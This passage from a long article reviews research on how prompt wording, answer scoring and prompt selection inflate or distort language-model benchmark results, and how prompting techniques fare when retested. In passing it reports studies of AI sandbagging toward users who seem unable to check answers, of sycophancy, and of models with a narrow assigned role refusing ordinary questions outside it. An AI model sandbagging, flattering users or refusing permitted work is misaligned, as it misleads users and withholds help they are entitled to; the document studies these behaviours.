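| C | 72, 74, 76, 70 | 73 | 72, 72, 71, 73 | 72 |

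The first runs are identical for the two models: 70, 76 and 72. A researcher who ran each wording once would report a standard deviation of 3.1 points for both and might recommend wording B. With four runs, Model M turns out to have no measurable sensitivity, since its averages are all the same and its scores simply vary from run to run. Model N really does respond to the wording. As a rule,

variance of the averages ≈ variance from wording + (variance between runs ÷ number of runs)

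For Model N, the variance of the averages is 9.3 and the variance between runs is 0.67. Subtracting a quarter of 0.67 leaves a variance of about 9.2 from wording alone, which is a standard deviation of 3.0 points. This subtraction requires more than one run per wording.

### Formatting, and the rules for scoring answers

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr, did a lot to establish the idea that models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. They changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Smaller effects were widespread, and other groups reported similar ones.

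Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring methods contributed to the measured effect of wording. Many studies use a fixed rule to find the answer in a model's text, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong if the model gives it in an unexpected form. To test their suspicion, Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of the prompts for six benchmarks, then scored the answers both with these methods and with another language model as judge.

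Their most striking case is Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on the ARC-Challenge science questions. Under the usual scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the version of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models on that benchmark also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

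I find this convincing for average scores on easy benchmarks, but less so for hard ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the same correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. On math problems, the usual scoring was already as stable as the judge, because its rule treated equivalent expressions as the same answer. So a good scoring rule can produce stable scores without a second model.

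Hua and colleagues also had people grade 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions in 12 versions each. On 73% of the questions overall, the model got either all 12 versions right or none, which they present as a sign of stability. On the other 27%, rewording the question changed whether the model got it right, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48%. They set the models to always pick the most likely token, so chance should have played little part. Wording still affected individual answers, but the effects mostly canceled out in the average.

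Some large effects on averages remain even with better scoring. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, in seven models on content in African languages. Phrasing a claim assertively increased sycophancy by 42.5 points with one family of prompts, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. A study that used only one family could therefore have found an effect about twice or half as large as a study that used another.

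### Please, or I order you

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) is the best demonstration of wording effects that cancel out. It tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each version of the prompt. One version began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". Even at temperature 0, the models didn't always give the same answer twice.

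Opening a prompt with "please" instead of the study's other opening raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. With 100 runs per opening, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so these gaps are far too big to be chance, even though the researchers picked the most extreme of 198 questions without correcting for that selection. Across the whole test, the choice of opening made no significant difference for GPT-4o. The only significant difference in six comparisons was for GPT-4o-mini, whose share of questions answered correctly in a majority of runs was 6.6 points higher with the polite prompt.

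Nobody knows why a model does better on one physics question with "please" and on another with "I order you", so a user can't tell in advance which opening to choose, even when the choice makes a 60-point difference. Telling the model how to format its answer was more useful. Leaving out that instruction cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 points, although it made no clear difference to the share it got right in most runs.

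Newer studies have also found small average effects from tone. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), ten personas and polite openings each changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. In finer breakdowns, 4 of 120 results changed by more than 2 points, with losses of up to 4 points, but so few could be due to chance because the results weren't corrected for the number of comparisons. Changing what the instructions asked for had a larger effect. A rule about uncertainty lowered accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions from 92.3% to 89.3%.

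*PILAPS* (2026), a test of understanding implied meaning in two languages, compared three wordings of a plain prompt. Average scores across eight models differed by only 0.26 points. When prompts asked the models to reason first, wording changed scores by about 1.5 points. Opposite effects in different models could still cancel out in these averages.

### A study of 132,000 prompts

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, August 2026; not the Xie and Liang of the Bayesian theory) claims to have found a "scaling law" of prompt sensitivity. The study used 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and math. One model rewrote each instruction in ten ways, a second answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had less spread in scores between versions, and a straight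 line accounted for 70% of the variation in spread.

The study's size doesn't make up for its design. Each version got only one answer, so the spread reflects both wording and chance, as in the first column of runs for Models M and N. Many versions also differed in meaning, since some added irrelevant stories and others made the request vaguer. The judge saw all 11 answers to an instruction together and was prompted to give different scores for even subtle differences, which builds some spread into the data. Scores that average close to 100 have little room to vary, so part of the "law" follows from the scale's upper limit.

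In the second half of the paper, a program rewrote prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. For coding tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77 to 83. (The paper's headline figure, a 40.7% reduction, refers to a different score, based on word overlap.) For creative writing, the spread fell by half, but the average also fell, from 79 to 73.

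The Bayesian account would predict that pattern, since a more specific prompt leaves less to infer. But the rewritten prompts often asked for something narrower. In the paper's example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request involving QuickSort, one particular sorting method. A user who wanted any working function gets more consistent answers but fewer options. Having fewer options may be a loss for a user who wanted an original poem.

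### Consistency in the models of late 2026

Models have become much better since most of these experiments. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, tests whether the newest ones are consistent on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, and the prompts in each family test the same skill with different names, order or visual details. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models and calculated how often each model would be right every time.

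| Model | One try (%) | Same prompt, right 4 times out of 4 (%) | All four prompts, right 4 times each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna (a smaller model) | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The top five models got 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Some of that fall is inevitable, because the strictest measure requires 16 right answers instead of one. If a model had a 97% chance on each answer and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right in 61% of the families. If it always got the same 3% of prompts wrong, it would do so in about 89%. The leading models are close to the case where the same prompts always fail. GPT-6.2 Astra lost only 0.3 points when it had to answer the same prompt correctly four times, so very little of its remaining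 unreliability comes from chance. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

In most of the families where one of the 12 best models failed, it failed on just one prompt of the four. This is weak evidence of prompt sensitivity, because the four prompts are related tasks with possibly different answers, not rewordings of one question. Kelly and colleagues also kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it, so the failure rate is higher than on ordinary easy questions. Different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The failures would be more scattered if each model had its own arbitrary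 reactions to wording. Some of these variants are probably harder to see, since errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

A smaller group of errors, 8% of wrong answers, do seem to come from a prompt that failed to convey the task. In these, the model missed a detail the researchers had changed, and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. On the Bayesian account, the famous riddle is so common in the training text that a few altered words aren't enough evidence that the puzzle is a different one.

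Wording made less difference in a longer task. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and main claims of 180 published studies and had it write and run its own analysis. Besides a neutral prompt, they tried one that encouraged it to find support for the claim and one that encouraged a skeptical test. The share of studies in which the model came very close to the published effect size differed by only 4 percentage points between the last two prompts, even though they differed in meaning and not just in phrasing.

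With the neutral prompt, the model achieved this in 24% of the 169 studies that gave a usable result. A difference of 4 points is about seven studies, too few to show whether framing has an effect. Still, the model had to test a specific claim by calculating the result from real data, so the prompt's tone had much less room to affect the result than in a one-line question. Removing the methods section from the paper the model received left the rate at 24%.

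## How choosing among many prompts creates false gains

A prompt's score depends on chance as well as wording, so a researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep a lucky one. This procedure, called prompt selection, makes the chosen prompt look better than it will be on new questions, even when all the prompts are equally good. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

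### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts, and the model's true accuracy with each of them is 70%. The researcher scores every prompt on 100 questions. The typical error of such a score, called its standard error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

If someone draws 20 random numbers from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the largest will be 1.87 on average. The best of the 20 prompts will therefore appear to score about

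70 + 1.87 × 4.6 = 78.6%

The whole gain of 8.6 points is false, and on new questions the winner will fall back to about 70%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.45 points and the false gain is 2.7 points. The same calculation for other numbers of prompts gives these false gains, in points:

| Equally good prompts tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
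| 100 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 12.6 | 4.0 |

Trying ten times as many prompts adds fairly little, but even five prompts are enough to produce a gain that looks respectable.

These numbers assume that the prompts' scores are independent. The scores are usually correlated, because researchers test every prompt on the same questions, and some questions are easy whatever the prompt. A test with many easy questions raises all the scores together, which gives no prompt an advantage. If the correlation between any two prompts' scores is ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the 8.6 points become 4.3.

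*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) provides data for a rough estimate of ρ. The study tested three open models on GsM8K problems using 60 system prompts, made by combining openings such as "You are an expert mathematician" with task descriptions and endings such as "This will be fun!" For Mistral-7B with step-by-step reasoning, the standard deviation of the 60 scores was 6.6 points on 10 questions and 1.8 points on 100. If the scores had been independent, chance alone would have produced standard deviations of about 15 and 5 points, so ρ must have been at least 0.8.

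The spread for Mistral-7B shrank by a factor of 3.6 when the number of questions rose tenfold. If the spread were pure chance, it would have shrunk by a factor of 3.2, so most of the difference between the 60 prompts was probably due to chance. For the two Llama 2 models, the spread shrank by less than a factor of 2, so more of the difference between prompts may have been real.

When prompts do differ in quality, the winner is usually both better and luckier than average. If quality and luck both follow bell curves, the real share of the winner's lead is

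variance of true accuracy ÷ (variance of true accuracy + variance from chance)

If the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and each measured score has a standard error of 4.6, only 30% of the best prompt's lead is real. The real share rises to 81% with 1,000 questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested such predictions on small models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. Across nine settings, with 8 to 256 questions used to choose the best version, the real share of that version's lead was close to the predicted share.

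It is still sensible to use the prompt with the highest score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from reporting that prompt's score on the same data used to select it.

### Choices that act like extra prompts

Everything a researcher can change after seeing a score increases the number of candidates to choose from. Two wordings, each combined with ten possible sets of solved examples, make 20 candidates. The rule for reading answers is also something a researcher can change. Battle and Gollapudi needed a rule that treated "30,000" and "30000" as the same number, which is harmless if it applies equally to every prompt. But if a researcher studies only the favorite prompt's errors and adjusts the rule until some of them count as correct, that prompt gains points that the others might also have gained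 if their errors had been studied.

Stopping as soon as a prompt scores well can also create a false gain. Suppose again that every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, with independent scores. A researcher who keeps writing prompts until one gets at least 75 of 100 questions right will need about six attempts on average.

Researchers can also choose among benchmarks. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) criticizes a study of "re-reading", a technique that repeats the question, for testing GPT models on three kinds of reasoning but Llama 2 models on only one. The paper doesn't show that anyone picked the favorable results, but readers can't rule it out.

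The same problem affects the choice of model. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), when equally good models are ranked on a leaderboard, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. Keeping the benchmark private doesn't solve this, because the error comes from the limited number of questions and would exist even if no model had seen them in training.

Unequal effort distorts comparisons of techniques as well as models. If a researcher tries 20 wordings of a new technique and only one of the old, the new one gets the advantage calculated above, plus any real improvement the extra attempts found.

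Even a baseline with "no technique" can be hard to define. Researchers measure the gain from chain-of-thought prompting against a baseline prompt that asks only for the final answer, but many models reason anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared this baseline with one that forces the model to answer immediately. Across 29 open models, switching baselines changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. The paper recommends the first baseline for teams that will ask their model only for answers in practice. Forcing an immediate answer is also an imperfect control, because it can change how some models answer in other ways.

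### Few-shot results that relied on many examples

Prompt selection can also hide how much data a method used. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers had often used large sets of labeled examples to choose their few-shot prompts. The GPT-3 team, for instance, tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve accuracy on validation data. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, the researcher has only the few examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

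They tested nine models, from a small relative of GPT-2 to the full GPT-3, on recalling facts such as Dante's birthplace. They had about 12 prompts and five solved examples for each of 41 types of fact. In cross-validation, one of their methods for choosing a prompt, they hid each example in turn and measured how well the model predicted it from the other four.

The prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Choosing a prompt was no easier for the full GPT-3. Cross-validation found its best prompt in 21% of cases, compared with 9% for a random guess, and in 5% of cases the chosen prompt did about 40% worse than average.

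Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated what models could do with a few examples. The gap they report may be somewhat too large, because they appear to have picked the "best" prompt by its score on the test questions, which would inflate that score. Their argument for counting the labeled questions used to choose a prompt holds whatever the size of the gap. If someone uses 1,000 labeled questions to choose a prompt with five examples, the fair comparison is with other methods that use 1,005 labeled questions, including methods that train the model on them.

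### EmotionPrompt's 115% improvement

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues added emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts. They called the technique EmotionPrompt and tried 11 phrases with six models on 45 tasks. The abstract reports relative improvements of 8.00% on Instruction Induction, a set of simple tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

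Vaugrante and colleagues used the published scores to recalculate the gains, taking the average of all 11 phrases instead of the best one. The gains were 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% overall.

The difference has two causes. Li and colleagues started from two sets of prompts, one written by people and the other by APE, an automatic search method. Here are the prompts' average BIG-Bench scores, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance.

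| Original prompts | No phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4%) | 11.92 (+17%) |
| Written by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 (+118%) | 7.47 (+213%) |

The average of +17% and +213% is 115%, which matches the headline. That figure therefore reflects both picking the best phrase after seeing the results and using a baseline close to random guessing, where a gain of a few points is a large percentage increase. Vaugrante and colleagues' 4.42% corresponds to the prompts written by people. Averaging over phrases but keeping both sets of prompts would still give 61%, so the weak baseline contributed more to the headline than the choice of phrase. Even with the best phrases, the APE prompts did worse than the human ones with no phrase.

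On Instruction Induction, the published averages reproduce the reported 8.00% gain if the best phrase is used each time. With the average phrase, the gain is 2.2%.

Li and colleagues also report average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. These numbers match those obtained by picking the best phrase separately for each model and each measure. For ChatGPT, the phrase that raised informativeness most, from 0.53 to 0.94, lowered truthfulness from 0.75 to 0.61. Averaged over all phrases and the three models tested, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

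A user can't choose the best phrase for each task without labeled questions from that task. The phrases' ranking also changed between benchmarks. "This is very important to my career" did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench. More recent work, such as *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), finds that fixed emotional phrases usually change average accuracy only slightly.

### Programs that search for prompts

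An automatic search can try far more prompts than a person would. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, works in four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model sees a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and guesses what instruction could have produced them. APE collects about 50 guesses.
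2. **Score.** The program runs each instruction on some of the training examples and measures its accuracy.
3. **Keep.** It discards the low scorers and tests the rest on more examples.
4. **Revise.** If needed, the model writes variations on the survivors, and the program scores those too.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the winning prompts on separate questions. These prompts matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 Instruction Induction tasks and on 17 of 21 BIG-Bench tasks. The revising step added little.

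APE also searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step". It found a sentence beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which raised an early OpenAI model's score on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used revision more. Its method, OPRO, shows the prompt-writing model the 20 best instructions so far, their scores and a few sample problems. The model writes eight new instructions, the program scores them, and the cycle repeats for up to 200 steps, so OPRO can try as many as 1,600 instructions.

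For Google's PaLM 2-L, OPRO produced the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the GSM8K test questions. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%. APE's sentence had done slightly better than "Let's think step by step" on another model, but on PaLM 2-L it scored 58.8%, 13 points lower.

The results table for OPRO lists the prompts with the highest test accuracy, so they were chosen partly by their scores on the test questions. This probably didn't matter much for PaLM 2-L, because picking the best of 20 equally good prompts on a test of 1,319 questions would add only about 2 points. For text-bison, another Google model, the best OPRO prompt beat the best human or APE prompt by just 2.9 points, and selection could explain most of that gain.

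The baseline is a bigger concern, because "Let's think step by step" came from experiments on an OpenAI model, while OPRO searched on PaLM 2-L itself. At the sixth step, after at most 48 attempts, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test. A person who tried a few dozen phrases on the same model might have found something similar.

The search scores were inflated. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on the questions used for the search was often 5 to 20 points higher than on the test. They consider this less harmful when all candidates' scores are inflated by similar amounts, because the best prompt still scores highest. That is a reasonable defense of using OPRO for choosing a prompt, but it gives no reason to trust the search score.

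Battle and Gollapudi had three models optimize their own prompts with DSPy, and some of the selected prompts were bizarre. The larger Llama 2 model's best prompt for one set of arithmetic problems told it to plot a course through turbulence and made its answer begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Another selected prompt said that the life of a president's advisor depended on the answer. A third told Mistral-7B to output "even" or "odd" according to the sum of two numbers, although that wasn't the task.

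Battle and Gollapudi suggest that an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning. Their own scores (in percent) don't support this.

| Model and number of questions | Optimized prompt, questions used to find it | Optimized prompt, other questions | No system prompt, same other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 10 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B, 100 | 43 | 39 | 35 |
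| Llama 2 13B, 100 | 40 | 46 | 47 |
| Llama 2 70B, 50 (Star Trek) | 66 | 52 | 60 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 (president's advisor) | 61 | 60 | 63 |

The Star Trek prompt did worse than no system prompt on questions not used in the search. The difference was only four questions out of 50, so it doesn't show that the prompt was harmful, but the result gives no sign that the prompt helped.

Battle and Gollapudi also conclude that automatic prompts generalize better than hand-written ones. But the automatic prompts won all 12 comparisons on the questions used to optimize them, while the hand-written prompts won 11 and tied one on the evaluation questions. Battle and Gollapudi seem to have chosen the hand-written prompts largely by their scores on those evaluation questions, so each kind had the advantage of selection where it won. A fair test would need a third set of questions that had not been used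 to choose either kind.

### What held-out questions can establish

If a researcher fixes the prompt before scoring it once on enough held-out questions, the score is a fair estimate of how well the model does with that prompt on questions of that kind. Real gains still appear when measured this way. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to search for better prompts for an agent that writes research reports. On 500 other tasks, which shared no topics with the first 24, the agent's average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than the one on the original 24 tasks, as the winner's curse predicts.

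Even with only two prompts to compare, a small set of examples is often not enough to show which is better. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking claims against evidence each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, their scores differed by more than 8 points.

Choosing prompts on a larger set of examples reduces false gains. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a program refined prompts for extracting facts from 150 hospital discharge notes, and the results were nearly the same on 150 notes it had not used. But the study measured how closely the results from different prompts agreed, not how often they were right.

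Held-out questions lose their value when information from them gets into the search. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) demonstrated this by deliberately giving a prompt optimizer examples from the test as feedback. Accuracy was 95.3% with these examples and 73.4% without them. A much less obvious leak occurs when a researcher checks every new prompt on the held-out set and keeps the best. This is prompt selection again, even if no test question ever appears in a prompt.

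Statistical corrections can help when there is no fresh data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes one that accounts for prompt selection. In tests on math questions with prompts tuned by DSPy, its estimates were off by less than 0.1 points on average. A method designed only to score many prompts efficiently had much larger errors.

Success on held-out questions also doesn't guarantee success on different kinds of questions. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that do well on new questions from the same source but worse on harder or slightly different tasks. Such prompts often grow longer during the search as they accumulate narrow instructions. OPRO's deep-breath prompt did beat the human-written phrases on two other sets of math problems, but only on the same model.

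### Conclusions that depend on the prompt

When researchers use a model to label data, the same freedom of choice can change what a study concludes about people. Kosch and Feger warned of this in general terms. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 37 social science labeling tasks, with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task.

One task was to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher might then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 such hypotheses, first with human labels and then with each model's labels, and counted how often the statistical conclusion changed.

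By choosing which combination of model and prompt to use, a researcher could find a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. For the hypotheses with a real difference, the researcher could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%.

These percentages describe the most favorable of 90 or more attempts, so they depend heavily on the number of attempts. With 90 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would get at least one false positive 99% of the time even with perfect labels. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to about 70%.

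More worryingly, even researchers who choose one reasonable combination and stick to it can reach wrong conclusions. With GPT-4o, the labels produced a false positive for 26% of the hypotheses with no real difference and missed 32% of the real differences. Baumann and colleagues put the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. The human labels also come from a limited sample, and if they give a p-value of 0.06 where the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts this as an error by the model. The error rate was highest near the 0.05 threshold but remained considerable further away. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and a limit of 20 tokens per answer left them almost no room to reason. Stronger models in the study made fewer errors, although the improvement slowed among the largest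 ones.

Better prompts did little to prevent errors. Whether a prompt had solved examples, and how detailed it was, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Following common advice about prompts therefore won't make the conclusions reliable. Wording may still matter, since the researchers compared only these broad features and could explain just 15% of the total variation.

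Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, but small samples miss many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but they increased missed effects by up to 60 points. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report results for every combination they tried.

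Reporting every combination shows disagreement between prompts, but it can't reveal an error they all share. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used a Mistral model to label opinions on abortion. The share labeled as against abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, but was 67.5% in the human labels.

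## What happened when prompting techniques were tested again

Held-out questions can expose a false gain within one study, but the researchers making a claim usually also choose the models, the tasks and the scoring rule. A replication changes some of these choices and tests the claim again with new data, and often with new models. Most retests of prompting techniques have found smaller gains than the original studies did, or none.

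A missing gain has three possible explanations:

- It was never real, and came from luck, prompt selection, a weak baseline or a scoring rule that favored one prompt.
- It was real, but only for the model or task on which researchers found it.
- It was real until later training absorbed it, so that newer models do by default what the prompt used to ask for.

To tell these apart, researchers would first rerun the original model on new questions. If the gain disappears, it was probably never real. If it remains, tests on other models of the same age would show whether it is specific to one model, and tests on newer models would show whether it fades as training improves. Hardly any replication does all of this, partly because companies retire old models. The original studies are also hard to compare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* surveyed work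 on methods that send a model a series of prompts and combine the results, and found that the studies used many different benchmarks and models.

### Five claims retested on six models

Vaugrante and colleagues, who also recalculated the gains from EmotionPrompt, retested five claims in June 2024. Four of them concern additions that are supposed to improve a model's answers:

- "Let's think step by step" after the task
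- a description of the model as an expert (ExpertPrompting)
- an emotional phrase (EmotionPrompt), picked at random for each task
- a second copy of the task (Re-Reading)

The fifth claim is about "sandbagging", a tendency to give worse answers to users who seem unable to check them. In the test, each task came after a short biography of a very educated or very uneducated user.

They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on 150 tasks from each of five benchmarks, which cover common sense, arithmetic, school science, yes-or-no questions that take several steps, and puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They picked the tasks by hand because the benchmarks contain many flawed ones. A simple program found punctuation errors in 10.9% of CommonsenseQA questions. Some odd questions seem to have been picked anyway, since the sample prompts include one about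 the alphabetically first state in which a lot of people play the fiddle, with "orchestra" and "violin case" among the options.

Scoring was more careful than in most such studies. The researchers used fixed rules to score clear answers, had GPT-4o judge unclear ones, and double-checked the results by hand. This table shows the average change across all models and benchmarks. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the addition had no effect.

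| Addition to the prompt | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0 | 0.80 |
| Expert description | +1 | 0.21 |
| Emotional phrase | +1 | 0.74 |
| Very educated user | −1 | 0.20 |
| Very uneducated user | −1 | 0.27 |

With samples of this size, a p-value of 0.74 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 points, so the reported gain from emotional phrases looks too high.

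Re-Reading was the exception, significantly improving both Llama 3 models. The largest gain for any other model was 2 points, for Claude 3 Opus, and it was not significant. The test statistics Vaugrante and colleagues report for Llama 3 imply gains of roughly 8 to 11 points if the models' accuracy was between 60% and 80%. The Llama 3 results are strong enough to remain significant after a correction for all the models and techniques tested.

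A gain that large is surprising, because the original Re-Reading study reported average gains of only 2.5 to 2.7 points. Leviathan and colleagues' explanation of why repetition helps doesn't obviously account for it, because they found that the benefit nearly disappeared when models reasoned before answering, and Vaugrante and colleagues let their models do so. One guess is that the Llama 3 models reasoned too little to restate the question for themselves.

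In the published version of the study, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2025) added two older open models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and a technique called Rephrase-and-Respond, in which the model restates the question before answering it. They again found almost no significant differences. The older models are useful because a gain that later training absorbed should still appear in them, provided they are capable enough to follow the instruction. The preprint's title was a question about a looming replication crisis in all research on model behavior, and the new, narrower title suits the evidence better.

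### How much the null results show

With 150 tasks per condition and accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin on a difference between two scores is about ±10 points, so a single null result in this study is weak evidence that a technique has no effect. Llama 3 8B's gain of 8.7 points on CommonsenseQA with emotional phrases, for example, was not significant. A single significant result is also weak evidence. Llama 3 70B lost a significant 11.3 points on StrategyQA when told to think step by step, but that instruction alone involved 30 comparisons, and one or two of them should be significant by chance.

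Pooling all six models and five benchmarks gives 4,500 answers per condition and a margin of about ±2 points. That rules out an average gain of 5 points from expert descriptions or emotional phrases on tasks like these, but not a gain of one point. The average can also hide a large gain in one or two models, as with Re-Reading. Because all six models answered the same 750 questions, the result depends more on the choice of questions than it would with 4,500 different ones.

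Vaugrante and colleagues say they only partly replicated Re-Reading, because the original study found gains with GPT models and they found none. But the margin of error for a single model with 750 tasks is about ±5 points. An original gain of 2.7 points is within that margin, so the studies don't contradict each other about GPT-3.5.

The result for "Let's think step by step" has a different problem, which is that many models reasoned before answering even without the phrase. Kojima and colleagues compared the phrase with a prompt that asked for the answer straight away, but the replication's baseline prompt told models only to put their final answer after a marker. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters without the phrase and 931 with it, and its accuracy was practically the same. The experiment therefore tested whether the instruction adds anything to what a model already does, not whether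 reasoning helps.

The results for GPT-3.5 are more informative, because it often answered without any reasoning unless told to reason. Vaugrante and colleagues found no significant gain for it either, although it benefited more than GPT-4o. They suspect that the phrase would have worked on models from GPT-3's generation and that developers have since trained newer models to reason by default. This third explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it on a model from the original study.

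Two of the retests also measured something different from the original studies. The evidence for ExpertPrompting came from a language model judge, which preferred answers generated with an expert description in the prompt 48.5% of the time. Such judges can reward detail and tone, so the original finding could be correct even if expert descriptions never make answers more accurate. The evidence for sandbagging came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A model that adapts to its user would probably change its answers more often on these questions than on arithmetic problems.

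### Expert roles

The advice to assign the model a role has outlasted most of the early prompting tips. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages users to give the model a role such as "math teacher" or "tax expert". The magazine reports that Meincke, Mollick and others in the group that compared "please" with "I order you" tested this advice. They gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. Some prompts cast the model as an expert in the subject, some as an expert in a different subject, and some as a layperson or a child.

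Telling a model to act as an expert did not consistently improve its answers over a prompt with no role, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. Matching the role to the question, such as using a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference. Unhelpful roles had clearer effects, and the instruction to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

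Giving a model the wrong expert role sometimes lowered accuracy too, partly because the model refused to answer questions outside that role's expertise. In some cases it refused in more than 10 of 25 attempts at a question. This matters for companies that put a narrow role in a system prompt, since their users may ask about other things.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found more variation between models. They tested nine open models from three families on 27 tasks totalling 21,575 questions. They used fixed roles, such as "an expert in biology", and roles that another model wrote for each question at three levels of detail, for example an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization. For each model and type of role, the effect was positive or not significant on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

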